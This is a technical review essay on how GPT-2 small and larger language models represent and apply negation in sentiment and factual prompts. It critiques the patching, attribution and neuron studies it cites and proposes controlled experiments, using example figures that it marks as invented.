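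Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, intervened on matched pairs such as "The movie was good" and "The movie was not good". He replaced the activations in one layer at a time and found that simple negation had its largest effect in the last layer, which seems to conflict with sentiment flipping after only a few layers. But he measured the effect with a sentiment classifier trained on the model's final layer, so replacing that layer's activations more or less replaces the classifier's input. Swapping "incredible" for "abysmal", which involves no negation, also had its largest effect there. His result therefore doesn't show where the model processes "not", and his experiment didn't test the sentiment direction.

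### Word order and where to look

Attention heads use only the current and earlier tokens, so negation can flip the sentiment activation at a word only if it comes before that word. In "Good it was not", a model that interprets the negation correctly will still have a positive sentiment activation at "Good" in the last layer.

The correction has to appear at a later token. It can appear as early as "not", where a head can attend to "Good" and a later component can write a negative value. It could also appear at the full stop or only at the last token of the prompt. A test that measures sentiment only at the negated word would count this sentence as a failure, even if the model then predicted a negative verdict. The same applies to more ordinary sentences, such as "I expected it to be good, but it wasn't".

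A negator can also come right before a word without negating it. In "not only good but moving", for example, a sentiment flip at "good" would be a mistake. Including such sentences would help distinguish a model that recognises negation from one that reacts to any nearby "not".

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied how six larger models represent negation during translation, using pairs of sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. They dealt with word order by reading the vectors at two places in each sentence, the first token of the negated verb and the last token of the sentence, usually the full stop. French puts "ne" before the verb and "pas" after it, so the vector at the verb can reflect only half of the negation. In Chinese, the tokenizer sometimes merges the negator and the verb into a single token. The lookup table already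 gives such a token the vector of a negated word, so there may be no flip between layers to find. English words like "dislike" raise the same issue when they are a single token.

### How positive is "not bad"?

A change of sign is a crude criterion, because negating a word rarely produces its exact opposite. "Not bad" is usually weaker praise than "good". In the example text, "You never fail" is high praise, whereas "Don't doubt it" is barely positive. "I don't like you" is probably about as negative as "I like you" is positive. A correct reading would therefore flip the sentiment of "fail", "doubt" and "like" by quite different amounts.

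Research on sentiment analysis has two simple rules for scoring a negated word. Reversal changes the sign of the word's score, so +5 becomes −5. Shift moves the score a fixed distance towards the opposite side. Maite Taboada and others described a dictionary-based system in 2011 that shifts scores by 4 on a scale from −5 to +5. A word rated +2 becomes −2, but one rated +5 only drops to +1. That seems right for a phrase like "not superb", which can describe something fairly good.

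Neither rule holds in general. In a 2016 study, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad had people rate negated phrases and found that the effect of negation varied with both the negator and the word. In their 2013 tests of negation, Richard Socher and the other creators of SST expected negation to make a positive sentence negative, but to make a negative sentence only less negative.

A flip of 107% is therefore not necessarily better than one of 69%. If "not bad" is weaker than "good", the DAS direction may overstate the effect of negation, and the 2-means direction may be closer to how people read the phrase. The published medians also don't show whether negation reverses each word's sentiment or shifts it by a fixed amount. If a typical word starts at −1 and ends at +0.69, the model might multiply every word's value by −0.69 or move every word by 1.69 towards the opposite sentiment.

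The two rules predict different results for strong words. "Not superb" should be more negative than "not decent" under reversal, but less negative, or even still positive, under shift. Plotting the late sentiment activation against the early one for words of different strengths would show which rule fits better. The existing 27 texts might be enough for a first look.

A third possibility is that the vector for "not Y" is approximately the vector for "Y" plus a vector for "not". Zhou and colleagues consider this plausible. When they plotted the negated and non-negated versions of their phrases, the two groups separated roughly along one direction. But a fixed "not" vector would move every word the same way by the same amount along the sentiment direction, so it could turn "fail" positive or "like" negative, but not both. If negation flips both words, something in the model has to take the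 word's own sentiment into account. Zhou and colleagues also point out that addition alone can't explain how models understand negation.

### A controlled test

A better test would start with sets of sentences that differ only in the word before the adjective: "The film was also good", "The film was not good" and "The film was very good", and the same three with "bad". When GPT-2 looks up a token's initial vector, it adds another vector for the token's position, so "good" would start with different vectors in "The film was good" and "The film was not good". Using "also" as a neutral filler gives "good" the same starting vector in all three sentences, so any later difference must come from the word before it.

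The effect of negation on a word $w$ at a given layer is then:

$$N(w) = s(\text{not } w) - s(\text{also } w)$$

Here are some invented sentiment activations for a late layer:

| Word | After "also" | After "very" | After "not" | $N(w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| bad | −2.0 | −3.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

In this example, "not good" is half as negative as "good" is positive, and "not bad" is only slightly positive, as we would hope. If later layers reversed sentiment in general, the "also" column would show "also good" turning negative too. The "very" column shows whether the model treats different modifiers differently. "Very good" should be more positive than "good", so a drop would suggest that any extra word interferes with the measurement.

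We can also separate the part of the effect that is the same for both words from the part that depends on their sentiment:

$$\text{common part} = \frac{N(\text{good})+N(\text{bad})}{2}, \qquad \text{opposing part} = \frac{N(\text{bad})-N(\text{good})}{2}$$

These come to −0.3 and 2.7. The common part might arise because "not" is slightly negative. If "not" only added a fixed vector, $N$ would be the same for both words and the opposing part would be zero. The measure also avoids the problem of centring, since the layer's average cancels when we subtract one sentiment activation from the other.

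This should be possible with far more than 27 texts. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, a study of factual statements, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) generated 12,000 matched pairs from eight templates, with seven forms of negation including "never" and "doesn't". They too used GPT-2 small. Nguyen and colleagues made 350 pairs per language and divided them into three groups with no verbs in common: one for fitting the direction, one for choosing the layer and other settings, and one for the final test. A sentiment test could divide its adjectives the same way.

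A measurement of how negation changes a word's sentiment should report results for every layer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes removing a negation direction at the last token of the prompt in four larger models. Removing it was most effective at layer 13 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 25 in Gemma-3-12B. Comparing two fixed layers, such as 1 and 10, could miss the effect in a different model.

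The remaining step is to test whether later components use the flipped value by changing it. In "The film was not good. Overall, it was very", the researcher would set the sentiment activation at "good" to its value in "The film was also good. Overall, it was very", leaving the rest of the vector alone. If the logit difference becomes more positive, later components use the flip. If it hardly changes, the model probably handles the negation some other way. The researcher should make the change in a middle layer, because after the 10th of 12 layers there is little computation left for it to affect. Replacing the activation with its own value should change nothing, and Al Mofael and colleagues ran this check on their patching.

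Nguyen and colleagues' interventions suggest that larger models do depend on this kind of information. During translation, they added the average difference in activations between negated and non-negated sentences to a sentence's activations. For sentences translated from English, this negated 87% to 99% of the translations, depending on the model. Subtracting the difference removed the negation in 77% to 95% of cases, and random directions typically had no effect. However, they added two to six times the natural difference at every token, a much larger change than restoring one word's normal value. They also changed activations along a negation direction, which may differ from the sentiment direction.

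The final answer needs to be measured separately, because a model can respond to a negation and still get the answer wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that adding a negation shifted the relative scores of two candidate answers in the right direction in 95% to 98% of cases across six models. But the models scored the correct answer higher only 45% to 58% of the time, with wrong completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". A sentiment model could similarly represent "good" as negative in "not good" and still call the film great.

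## Finding the heads and neurons that apply a negation

In "I don't like you", the sentiment activation at "like" starts out positive in GPT-2 small and turns negative within a few layers. Only attention heads and MLPs add to the residual stream, so some combination of them must make this change. Tigges and colleagues suspected "significant MLP involvement" in their 2023 preprint, but they concentrated on attention heads, and their evidence about neurons takes up about a page of an appendix. Two studies from 2026 look for the mechanism of negation more systematically, but they use sentences about facts and categories rather than opinions.

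### Neurons that write to the sentiment direction

Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, so a researcher can compare that vector with the sentiment direction without running any text. Tigges and colleagues did this for the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small and found that a few align with the sentiment direction far more closely than the rest. If the vectors pointed in random directions, the largest cosine similarity among that many neurons would be about 0.15. The axis of the researchers' histogram runs from −0.4 to 0.4, so the neurons at the extremes probably have much larger similarities than chance would produce.

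The researchers looked up some of these neurons on Neuroscope, a website that shows the passages on which each neuron fires most strongly. They describe four:

| Neuron | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| L3N1605 | "hesitate" after a negation |
| L5N671 | Negative words after a contraction such as "didn't" or "doesn't" |
| L6N828 | "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative |
| L6N1237 | "but" after "not bad" |

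L3N1605 and L5N671 fire at the negated word, so they could help flip its sentiment activation. Their layers are also early enough, since "fail" and "doubt" turn positive after only a few layers. The two neurons in layer 6 fire at a later connecting word, where the sentiment is about to change. They may represent what the writer is likely to say next, so they are weaker evidence about how the model processes "not".

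L3N1605 and L5N671 respond to negative words, which negation should make more positive. In "not good", negation should instead make "good" more negative, but none of the four neurons responds to a positive word after "not". Some component must make "like" more negative when it is negated, but the researchers don't identify it.

The examples also come only from the neurons most aligned with the sentiment direction, and Tigges and colleagues don't report how many of these they checked or how many had no clear interpretation. A list of the strongest activations can make a neuron look more specialised than it is, because it omits texts on which the neuron fires weakly. Even a neuron with a cosine similarity of 0.4 has 84% of its output vector's squared length in other directions, so changing sentiment may be a side effect of something else it does.

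### Tracing "I would not hesitate"

To find out what makes L3N1605 fire, Tigges and colleagues used direct logit attribution, which splits a model's output into contributions from its components. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum. Let $e$ be the vector from the initial lookup at the last token, and $o_c$ the output that component $c$ adds there. The model scores each possible next word $t$ by multiplying the final stream by a fixed vector $u_t$. Leaving out constant terms, we get:

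$$\text{logit}(t) = \frac{u_t\cdot\left(e+\sum_c o_c\right)}{\sigma} = \frac{u_t\cdot e}{\sigma}+\sum_c\frac{u_t\cdot o_c}{\sigma}$$

The model divides by $\sigma$ to bring the vector to a standard size. If we hold $\sigma$ at the value it took on this text, we can split the logit into one share per component, and the shares add up exactly to the logit.

A neuron's input is also a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, so the same method works for it. We replace $u_t$ with the neuron's input weights and count only the components that come before it. For L3N1605, these include the attention heads in layer 3, because in GPT-2 each layer's heads add their outputs to the stream before that layer's MLP reads it.

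The researchers compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". The word "hesitate" is in the same position in both, so it starts with the same vector, and any difference in the neuron's input must come from heads and MLPs. These invented numbers show how the comparison works:

| Contribution to the neuron's input | After "not" | After "always" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial lookup | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
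| Head L1H0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| MLP in layer 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Heads L3H10 and L3H11 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Everything else | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1.5 | −1.2 | 2.7 |

The neuron's nonlinear function turns the input of 1.5 after "not" into an activation of about 1.4, and the input of −1.2 after "always" into about −0.1. The neuron therefore adds its vector to the residual stream after "not" and adds almost nothing after "always".

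In the real model, the components in the table (L1H0, L3H10, L3H11 and the layer 2 MLP) contributed most to the difference. The researchers don't give the sizes of these contributions. L1H0 has an obvious role. At "hesitate", it attends to the previous token if that token is "not", but not if it is "always", so it can bring information about the negation to "hesitate" before layer 2.

A few neurons in the layer 2 MLP account for most of the difference. One of them, L2N1154, fires on words like "not", "no" and "don't". It also fires at "hesitate" in "I would always hesitate", but not in "I would not hesitate", where it fires at "not".

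This is the opposite of what we would expect from a negation detector. A plausible explanation is that L2N1154 responds to "hesitate" because the word is a little like a negation itself, meaning to hold back from doing something, and that a preceding "not" cancels this meaning. If the neuron's output lowers the input to L3N1605, its inactivity after "not" would help L3N1605 to activate. This explanation is a guess, because Tigges and colleagues don't report the sign of L2N1154's contribution to L3N1605.

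Direct logit attribution also leaves out indirect effects. If L1H0 switches L2N1154 off at "hesitate", some of the effect that the method attributes to the layer 2 MLP comes from L1H0. Path patching could isolate this indirect effect by changing only L1H0's contribution to that MLP's input.

Tigges and colleagues call these examples "anecdotal", but they also write that the neurons "seem to play a critical role" in updating sentiment after a negation. "Anecdotal" is more accurate, because they traced one neuron on one pair of sentences and report no test of whether removing any of the neurons stops the sentiment from flipping.

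The choice of phrase also calls for caution, because "Do not hesitate to contact us" is a stock phrase that GPT-2 will have seen many times in training, and the model may have a dedicated neuron for it. GPT-2 could handle negation with a general rule or with a large collection of neurons for common phrases. L5N671 seems more general than L3N1605, but the examples aren't enough to tell which method GPT-2 uses. A test on rare combinations such as "not dither" would help, because a model that had only memorised common phrases should fail to flip their sentiment.

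### Middle-layer heads in GPT-2

Al Mofael and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small, using their 12,000 matched pairs of affirmative and negated statements. They measured the model's response with a Negation Effect Score (NES). If $t$ is a target word, $a$ the affirmative text before it and $n$ the negated text, then:

$$\text{NES} = \log P(t\mid a) - \log P(t\mid n)$$

A score of zero means that the negation leaves the target's probability unchanged. A negative score means that the target is more probable after the negation, which the researchers count as a success. They count a positive score as a failure. The last column below converts their average scores into ratios.

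| Template | Mean NES | "Failures" | Target's probability, affirmative ÷ negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 2.04 | 100.0% | 7.7 |
| Ability | 0.96 | 60.3% | 2.6 |
| Likes | 3.76 | 100.0% | 43 |
| Job | 1.30 | 83.7% | 3.7 |
| Colour | 0.99 | 86.3% | 2.7 |
| Has an object | 0.08 | 50.8% | 1.1 |
| In a container | 1.88 | 55.0% | 6.6 |
| Drives a vehicle | −2.26 | 24.6% | 0.1 |

For facts, this scoring seems backwards. "France" should be more likely after "Paris is the capital of" than after "Paris is not the capital of", so a model that handles the negation correctly should have a positive score. By the published formula, GPT-2 lowered the target's probability in every example about capitals, which the paper counts as a 100% failure rate. For statements about invented people, such as who drives what, neither sign is clearly correct.

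To find the heads that apply a negation, the researchers ran the model on the affirmative text, saved the attention heads' output at its last token, and inserted it into the run on the negated text. They did this for each layer and then for each head. Layers 4 to 6 had the largest effects, particularly heads L5H11 and L4H4. The detailed head tests used 1,340 sentences about abilities, 268 for each of five forms of negation. The researchers chose the heads using 938 of these sentences and tested them on the other 402.

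Setting the chosen heads' outputs to zero in the negated run raised the NES for all five forms of negation, including "never" and "can't". Removing random heads had little effect. By the researchers' formula, the rise means the target became less probable after the negation, which is a better response when the statement being negated is true. But they interpret the rise as weaker sensitivity to negation. At one point they also suggest that removing the heads can "indirectly help the model respect the negation cue", which contradicts that interpretation.

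The patching results have a similar problem. If the heads carried the information that a sentence is negated, inserting their outputs from the affirmative run into the negated run should move the target's probability towards its affirmative value and the NES towards zero. The average NES for the ability template starts at 0.96, so it should have fallen, but it rose. Unless the balanced subset of sentences had a negative average, the patch moved the model further from its affirmative behaviour.

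The paper's "rescue" experiment doesn't resolve this. A rescue normally restores what the ablation removed, to check that the model's behaviour recovers. Here, the researchers instead inserted the heads' outputs from the affirmative sentence. Setting a head's output to zero and then replacing it is the same as replacing it directly, so the experiment repeats the patching test with several heads at once. It raised the NES further, which the researchers acknowledge is not a recovery.

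They then tested the same heads on xNot360, an outside set of 360 sentence pairs. The average NES was 0.762 before any intervention, 0.755 after removing the heads, and 0.764 after inserting their affirmative outputs. The effect of removing the heads therefore changed direction, and the researchers suggest that the heads interact differently with more natural text. But a change of 0.007 alters the ratio of the two probabilities by less than 1%, which is too small to be good evidence of either a shared mechanism or a reversal.

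The study shows that a few middle-layer heads affect predictions in negated sentences more than random heads do, but not that those heads apply the negation. The researchers intervened only at the last token before the target. If the target is "jump" in "cannot jump", for example, that token is the negation itself, so the experiment can't show how information about "not" reaches a later word. The researchers also didn't trace the MLPs in detail, and they used no templates about whether something is good or bad.

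### Suppressing the old meaning or constructing a new one

Zhou and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". With suppression, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. With construction, it first builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which raises the scores of animals such as mammals.

In "not good", suppression would remove the positive sentiment of "good" and leave the activation at that word near the average, while construction would make the activation negative. The sign changes in GPT-2 small therefore fit construction better, if negation causes them.

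The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and checked many of the results in Mistral-7B. They wrote 81 pairs of questions by hand, used GPT-4 to expand the set to 162, and put each pair into four templates, which gave 648 pairs of prompts. The affirmative prompt in each pair has "indeed" where the negated one has "not", so the later words are in the same positions in both.

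Information about "not" reaches the last token of the negated phrase by layer 4. To find out which heads carry the result from there to the end of the prompt, the researchers restricted the heads at the prompt's final token to attending only to that token and the first token in the prompt, so these heads could no longer bring in anything from the negated phrase. This is a fairly small change, because in Llama those two tokens already receive 79.5% of the final token's attention on average.

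Restricting a few layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. The researchers also used path patching to replace the attention outputs at the last token with those from the affirmative prompt, and the middle layers again mattered most. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that these layers help the model answer negated questions.

The researchers used the logit lens to see what the heads contribute. This technique multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output weights, as though it were the final vector, and lists the words whose scores it would raise or lower. It uses the same arithmetic as direct logit attribution, applied to the whole vocabulary. When the prompt contained "not" with "gas", the middle-layer attention outputs raised the score of "solid", and for "not in Asia" they raised the score of "America". They also lowered the scores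 of some words related to the negated concept, such as "Europeans" when the concept was Europe.

The researchers then had another language model check the ten words raised most and the ten lowered most in layers 10 to 18. It found a word related to the negated meaning among the raised words in more than 80% of examples, and a word related to the original concept among the lowered words in more than 30%. Both were most common at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model they studied uses both mechanisms, and that construction contributes more.

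The two percentages are not directly comparable. An example counted as construction if even one matching word appeared in any of nine ten-word lists, and many more words fit "not in Asia" than fit "Asia". The check also covered only negated prompts. "Gas" and "solid" often occur together, so the heads might raise "solid" even when the prompt is about things that are gases. Running the same check on affirmative prompts would show how much of the 80% depends on "not". The peak at layer 14 is more convincing than the 80%, because accidental matches would probably be spread more evenly across the layers.

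The later MLPs seem to turn this representation into an answer. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the outputs of Llama's most important MLPs, in roughly layers 17 to 25, into separate features. For a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". But they checked roughly 50 features by hand for each of about 20 prompts, and found only 13, across 8 prompts, that they could interpret as promoting an answer. These examples illustrate how the MLPs construct an answer, but don't show how common this is.

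### Shortcut heads that work against the negation

The same models often gave the answer that would be right without the "not". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to shortcut heads, which respond to the association between a concept and its usual answers, such as the one between "fly" and "bird". To test this, they restricted all the attention heads at the last token from a given layer onwards, and tried each layer as the starting point. The table shows the best result for each model.

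| Model | Normal accuracy on negated prompts | Accuracy with later heads restricted | Starting layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |

Guessing between the two candidate answers would give 50% accuracy. Taking the best of many layers somewhat exaggerates the improvement, but probably can't explain gains of 15 to 20 points. Accuracy on affirmative prompts stayed close to normal, so the intervention didn't just make the models favour the opposite answer. In Llama, restricting only a few layers around layer 17 also helped.

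The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the later heads can't be the only cause of the errors. Because the method switches off every head in a layer at the last token, it shows that attention in these layers lowers accuracy on balance, but not which heads act as shortcuts.

In checkpoints from OLMo-2's training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on and later recovered. The researchers suggest that the shortcut heads could have formed at that early stage, although they found that the model was already sensitive to negation early in training. A sentiment model could have a similar conflict, with some heads carrying the negated meaning of "not good" to the last token and others carrying the ordinary meaning of "good", but the experiments did not test this on a sentiment task.

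### Why the layers differ between studies

Hatua got very different results for GPT-2. When he swapped positive and negative words, the effect was largest in layers 0 to 3. For context effects such as negation and sarcasm, he found no peaks in layers 4 to 7, where Al Mofael and colleagues found their most influential heads. The effect of simple negation peaked in layer 11, the last layer.

| Study | Model | What the researchers examined | Layers |
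|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Neurons that fire at a negated word | 3 and 5 |
| Al Mofael and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Attention outputs just before the target word | 4 to 6 |
| Hatua | GPT-2 small | Effect of replacing activations on a final-layer classifier | 11 for simple negation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | "Not" readable at the negated phrase | By layer 4 of 32 |
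| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Attention to the negated phrase from the last token | Around 14 of 32 |

Most of these results are compatible because they describe different stages. A model can combine "not" and "good" at the word "good" in layer 3, move the result to the last token in the middle layers, and have the complete answer at that token only in the final layers. Hatua's late peak probably reflects his use of a final-layer classifier.

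His early peak for sentiment words occurs because replacing a word's activation just after the lookup is almost the same as replacing the word. In later layers, other tokens have already copied some of the word's information, so the replacement changes less. The peak shows where the word's information starts out, but it does not mean that layers 0 to 3 ignore the context, since L1H0 already distinguishes "not hesitate" from "always hesitate" in layer 1.

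Hatua found that double negation peaked in layer 1, which seems to place negation early, but the peak could come entirely from ordinary sentiment words. His test pairs replace "wasn't bad at all, actually decent" with "wasn't good at all, actually disappointing", which changes those words and keeps the negation. His totals are also inconsistent. He defines 14 kinds of context but reports results for 15, and he describes eight of them as both 57% and 53% of the total.

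The results agree better in Llama-3.1-8B. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, removing a negation direction at the last token worked best at layer 13, close to the heads around layer 14. Layer 13 is a little under halfway through the model, which would correspond to layer 5 in GPT-2 small, the layer that contains L5H11. But models don't have to place the same computation at the same relative depth, and it is doubtful whether L5H11 applies the negation at all.

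### How an older network handled "not"

Recurrent networks can process negation in a different order. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied a recurrent network they had trained to classify Yelp reviews. The network keeps a single state that it updates after each word. Earlier work had found that such a network stores its running estimate of a review's sentiment as a position along a line, with positive words pushing the state one way and negative words the other.

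Counting words explains most of the network's performance. When the researchers shuffled the words in each review, accuracy fell by only about 4%, to a level close to that of a simple model that ignores word order. To find out how the network achieved the rest of its accuracy, they looked for words that change how it responds to the words that follow. These included "not" and "never", along with intensifiers such as "extremely".

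"Not" works by pushing the state off the line, to a region where the next word has a different effect. Let $h^*$ be a state on the line, $h_{\text{not}}$ the state after "not", and $J(h)$ a matrix that describes how the network responds to new input in state $h$. If $x$ is the next word and $w$ the weights that turn the state into a verdict, then "not" changes the word's effect by approximately:

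$$w\cdot\left[J(h_{\text{not}})-J(h^*)\right]x$$

The change in a word's effect on the verdict is close to zero after "the", whatever the word is. After "not", the change is typically negative for positive words and positive for negative words. In an artificial language that the researchers created, "good" normally adds 1 to the verdict but subtracts 1 after "not", so the change is −2.

The displacement fades over the next 5 to 10 words, which limits how many words the negation affects. Two directions, both perpendicular to the sentiment line, captured 96.2% of the variation among the displacements, with negations at one end and intensifiers at the other. In the artificial language, removing the network's response along the corresponding directions also removed the modifier's effect.

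The recurrent network therefore changes its state before it processes "good", so "good" can count as negative from the start. A transformer looks up the same positive vector for "good" every time and has to correct it in later layers, so the sentiment can flip between layers. Besides a sentiment direction, both designs need a separate signal that a negation is present and a nonlinear step that combines this signal with the word.

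### How a transformer could compute "not good"

These findings suggest a possible sequence for "The film was not good. Overall, it was very", although no experiment has followed all of it in one model:

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup table gives "good" a positive sentiment activation. | Shown | Sentiment directions separate positive and negative adjectives from the start in GPT-2 small. |
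| A head copies information about "not" to "good". | Suggested | L1H0 attends from "hesitate" to "not" in GPT-2 small. In Llama, the information reaches the negated phrase by layer 4. |
| MLP neurons respond to the combination of "not" and "good". | Suggested | L3N1605 and L5N671 respond to negated negative words, but the published examples include no neuron for negated positive words. |
| These neurons make the sentiment activation at "good" negative. | Untested | Activations flip for similar words, but the researchers did not trace the change to particular components. |
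| Middle-layer heads carry the negated meaning to the last token. | Suggested | Heads around layer 14 do this in Llama for facts and categories. |
| Other heads carry the ordinary meaning of "good" and favour a positive answer. | Untested for sentiment | Attention from about layer 17 onwards has a similar effect in Llama for facts and categories. |

The untested step at "good" would be fairly easy to investigate with the matched sentences "The film was not good" and "The film was also good". The difference in the sentiment activation of "good" at a later layer splits exactly into contributions from the components up to that layer:

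$$s(\text{not good})-s(\text{also good})=\sum_c\left[o_c(\text{not good})-o_c(\text{also good})\right]\cdot d$$

Here $o_c$ is what component $c$ adds at "good", and $d$ is the sentiment direction. Unlike direct logit attribution, this calculation needs no assumption about $\sigma$, because it uses the stream before the model rescales it. Repeating it for a few hundred adjectives would show whether the same neurons contribute each time, as expected if the model applies a general rule, or whether each phrase depends on different neurons. Setting the largest contributors to their values from the "also" sentence would then test whether they cause the flip, and whether the model still predicts a negative verdict without them.

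## Tracing the attention heads that carry sentiment to the answer

In "I thought this movie was superb, I loved it. Conclusion: This movie is", the words "superb" and "loved" express the sentiment, but GPT-2 small predicts the next token from the vector at "is". Only attention heads can move information between tokens, so at least one head must move the sentiment to "is". Tigges and colleagues traced this task to nine of the model's 144 heads using path patching, a method that Kevin Wang and others introduced in 2022.

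### Patching one route at a time

Activation patching can show that a head matters, but not how. The head may write sentiment directly to the last token, or to an earlier token from which another head reads it. Path patching distinguishes these cases by changing only what one component, the receiver, gets from another, the sender.

Let $x$ be the original prompt and $x'$ the matching prompt with the opposite sentiment. If the sender adds $o(x)$ to the residual stream and the receiver normally reads $r$, the patch is:

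$$r \mapsto r + o(x') - o(x)$$

Everything else before the receiver keeps its value from $x$. The receiver and all later components then recompute their outputs, and the researcher measures the change in the logit difference.

As an invented example, suppose the model favours the positive words by 3.0, and patching the whole output of head 7.1 reduces this to 2.6. If patching only the route from 7.1 to head 8.5 reduces it to 2.8, then half of 7.1's effect passes through 8.5.

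To find a whole circuit (the set of components that together perform a task), the researchers worked backwards from the answer:

1. Make the final residual stream at the last token the receiver, and patch each head's route to it in turn.
2. Look at which tokens the heads with the largest effects attend to.
3. Make those heads the receivers, and find the earlier heads that influence them most.
4. Repeat with the new heads.

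The first round is almost the same calculation as direct logit attribution, because it changes only one head's direct contribution to the final vector. If a head's useful output is at "movie", that output reaches "is" only through another head, so finding the first head takes a second round.

### Where a head looks

A head's attention weights can be a poor guide to what it reads. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text when they have nothing useful to copy, and the value vector there is often very short. Tigges and colleagues therefore used value-weighted attention for some heads, which multiplies each weight by the length of the token's value vector. They credit the idea to 2020 work by Goro Kobayashi and others. These invented numbers show the difference it can make:

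| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 20% |
| "superb" | 0.12 | 4.0 | 0.48 | 60% |
| "movie" | 0.08 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 20% |

This head puts most of its raw attention on the first token, but most of its value-weighted attention, which scales attention by the length of each token's value vector, is on "superb". A long value vector could also carry information about grammar or topic, so value-weighted attention only suggests what a head does, and path patching is needed to confirm it.

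### Nine heads in GPT-2 small

Tigges and colleagues found that heads at "is" read sentiment directly from the adjective and the verb, which is the simplest way for the model to do the task, but that some of the sentiment reaches "is" indirectly, through other tokens.

In the first round, they kept the four heads that reduced the logit difference by at least 5% (8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4). Heads 10.1 and 10.4 attended mostly to the adjective and the verb. Head 8.5 attended mostly to the second "movie", which has no sentiment of its own, and head 9.2 attended to both that token and the adjective.

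The researchers then made heads 8.5 and 9.2 the receivers and found heads 7.1 and 7.5, which attend from the second "movie" back to the adjective and the verb. Patching the paths from 7.1 and 7.5 through 8.5 and 9.2 shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%, respectively. They did not find this effect at other token positions, which supports the idea that the model stores sentiment at "movie" and reads it from there. With lower thresholds, they also found heads 6.4, 9.10 and 11.9, which had weaker effects.

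| Heads | Position at which they write | What they read |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | Second "movie" | Adjective and verb |
| 8.5, 9.10 | "is" | Second "movie" |
| 9.2 | "is" | Adjective and second "movie" |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | "is" | Adjective and verb |

The heads that write to "movie" are in layers 6 and 7, and those that read from it are in layers 8 and 9, so the later heads can read what the earlier ones wrote. Ordinary activation patching also supports this path, since the residual stream at the second "movie" affected the answer in layers 8 and 9, after the earlier heads had written to it.

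In these prompts, the second "movie" always comes immediately before "is", so head 8.5 might simply copy from the previous token, whatever it is. The researchers' name for the head, "summary reader", would then be too specific. The sentiment would still pass through "movie", but only because of the word's position. A prompt ending in "This movie, in my opinion, is" would test whether the head reads from "movie" or from the previous token.

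Heads 10.1 and 10.4 could also be copying the adjective instead of reading its sentiment. "Perfect", the adjective in the researchers' activation patching chart, is one of the answer words. Using only the test adjectives would rule this out.

### How much the nine heads explain

To validate the circuit, Tigges and colleagues patched all nine heads at the adjective and the verb. They presumably changed what the heads read at those two words, since the heads write their useful output elsewhere. They did this once along the sentiment direction alone and once along all directions:

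| Patch | Predictions that flipped | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction only | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| All directions | 97% | 75% |

These drops must be on the patching scale, where 100% is a full reversal. If a quarter of the original logit difference had remained, 97% of the predictions could hardly have flipped. On this scale, an average logit difference of 3 becomes −0.3 when the researchers patch only the sentiment direction, and −1.5 when they patch everything.

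The flip rates are so far apart because the sentiment direction alone moves the average answer just past the undecided point, so many individual answers stop slightly short of it. The drops better measure the direction's share, which is 73% of what the nine heads transmit from these words. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the direction accounts for most of the circuit's function.

The other 27% could come from sentiment along other directions, from the identity of the adjective if some heads copy it, or from an imprecise fit. In the simplest case, where the words differ along exactly the direction that the heads respond to, patching along a direction at an angle $\alpha$ to it gives $\cos^2\alpha$ of the full effect, so an error of 31° would reduce the effect to 73%. In GPT-2 small, different fitting methods give directions up to 43° apart, and the researchers don't specify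 which method they used here. The missing 27% is therefore weak evidence for a second sentiment direction.

Patching all directions moves the answer three quarters of the way to the full reversal that swapping the words themselves would produce on average. MLPs can't move information from the adjective to "is", so other heads must carry the rest of the sentiment information or partly compensate for the patch.

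The validation also lacks a comparison with other heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which studies cases where a suggested answer changes a model's choice, shows why one is needed. Patching three heads that read the suggestion reversed 17 of 76 such changes, but patching three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10. Without the result for random heads, the 17 reversals would have looked like much stronger evidence for a specialised circuit.

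A stricter test keeps only the circuit and ablates every other head. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) did this for 38 of 672 heads, found by path patching in five stages. With the other heads replaced by their averages, accuracy was 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads. The nine sentiment heads are a similar share of GPT-2 small (6% of its heads), so the same test would be easy to run and would show whether they can do the task without the other 135.

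### Stories with two characters in Pythia-2.8B

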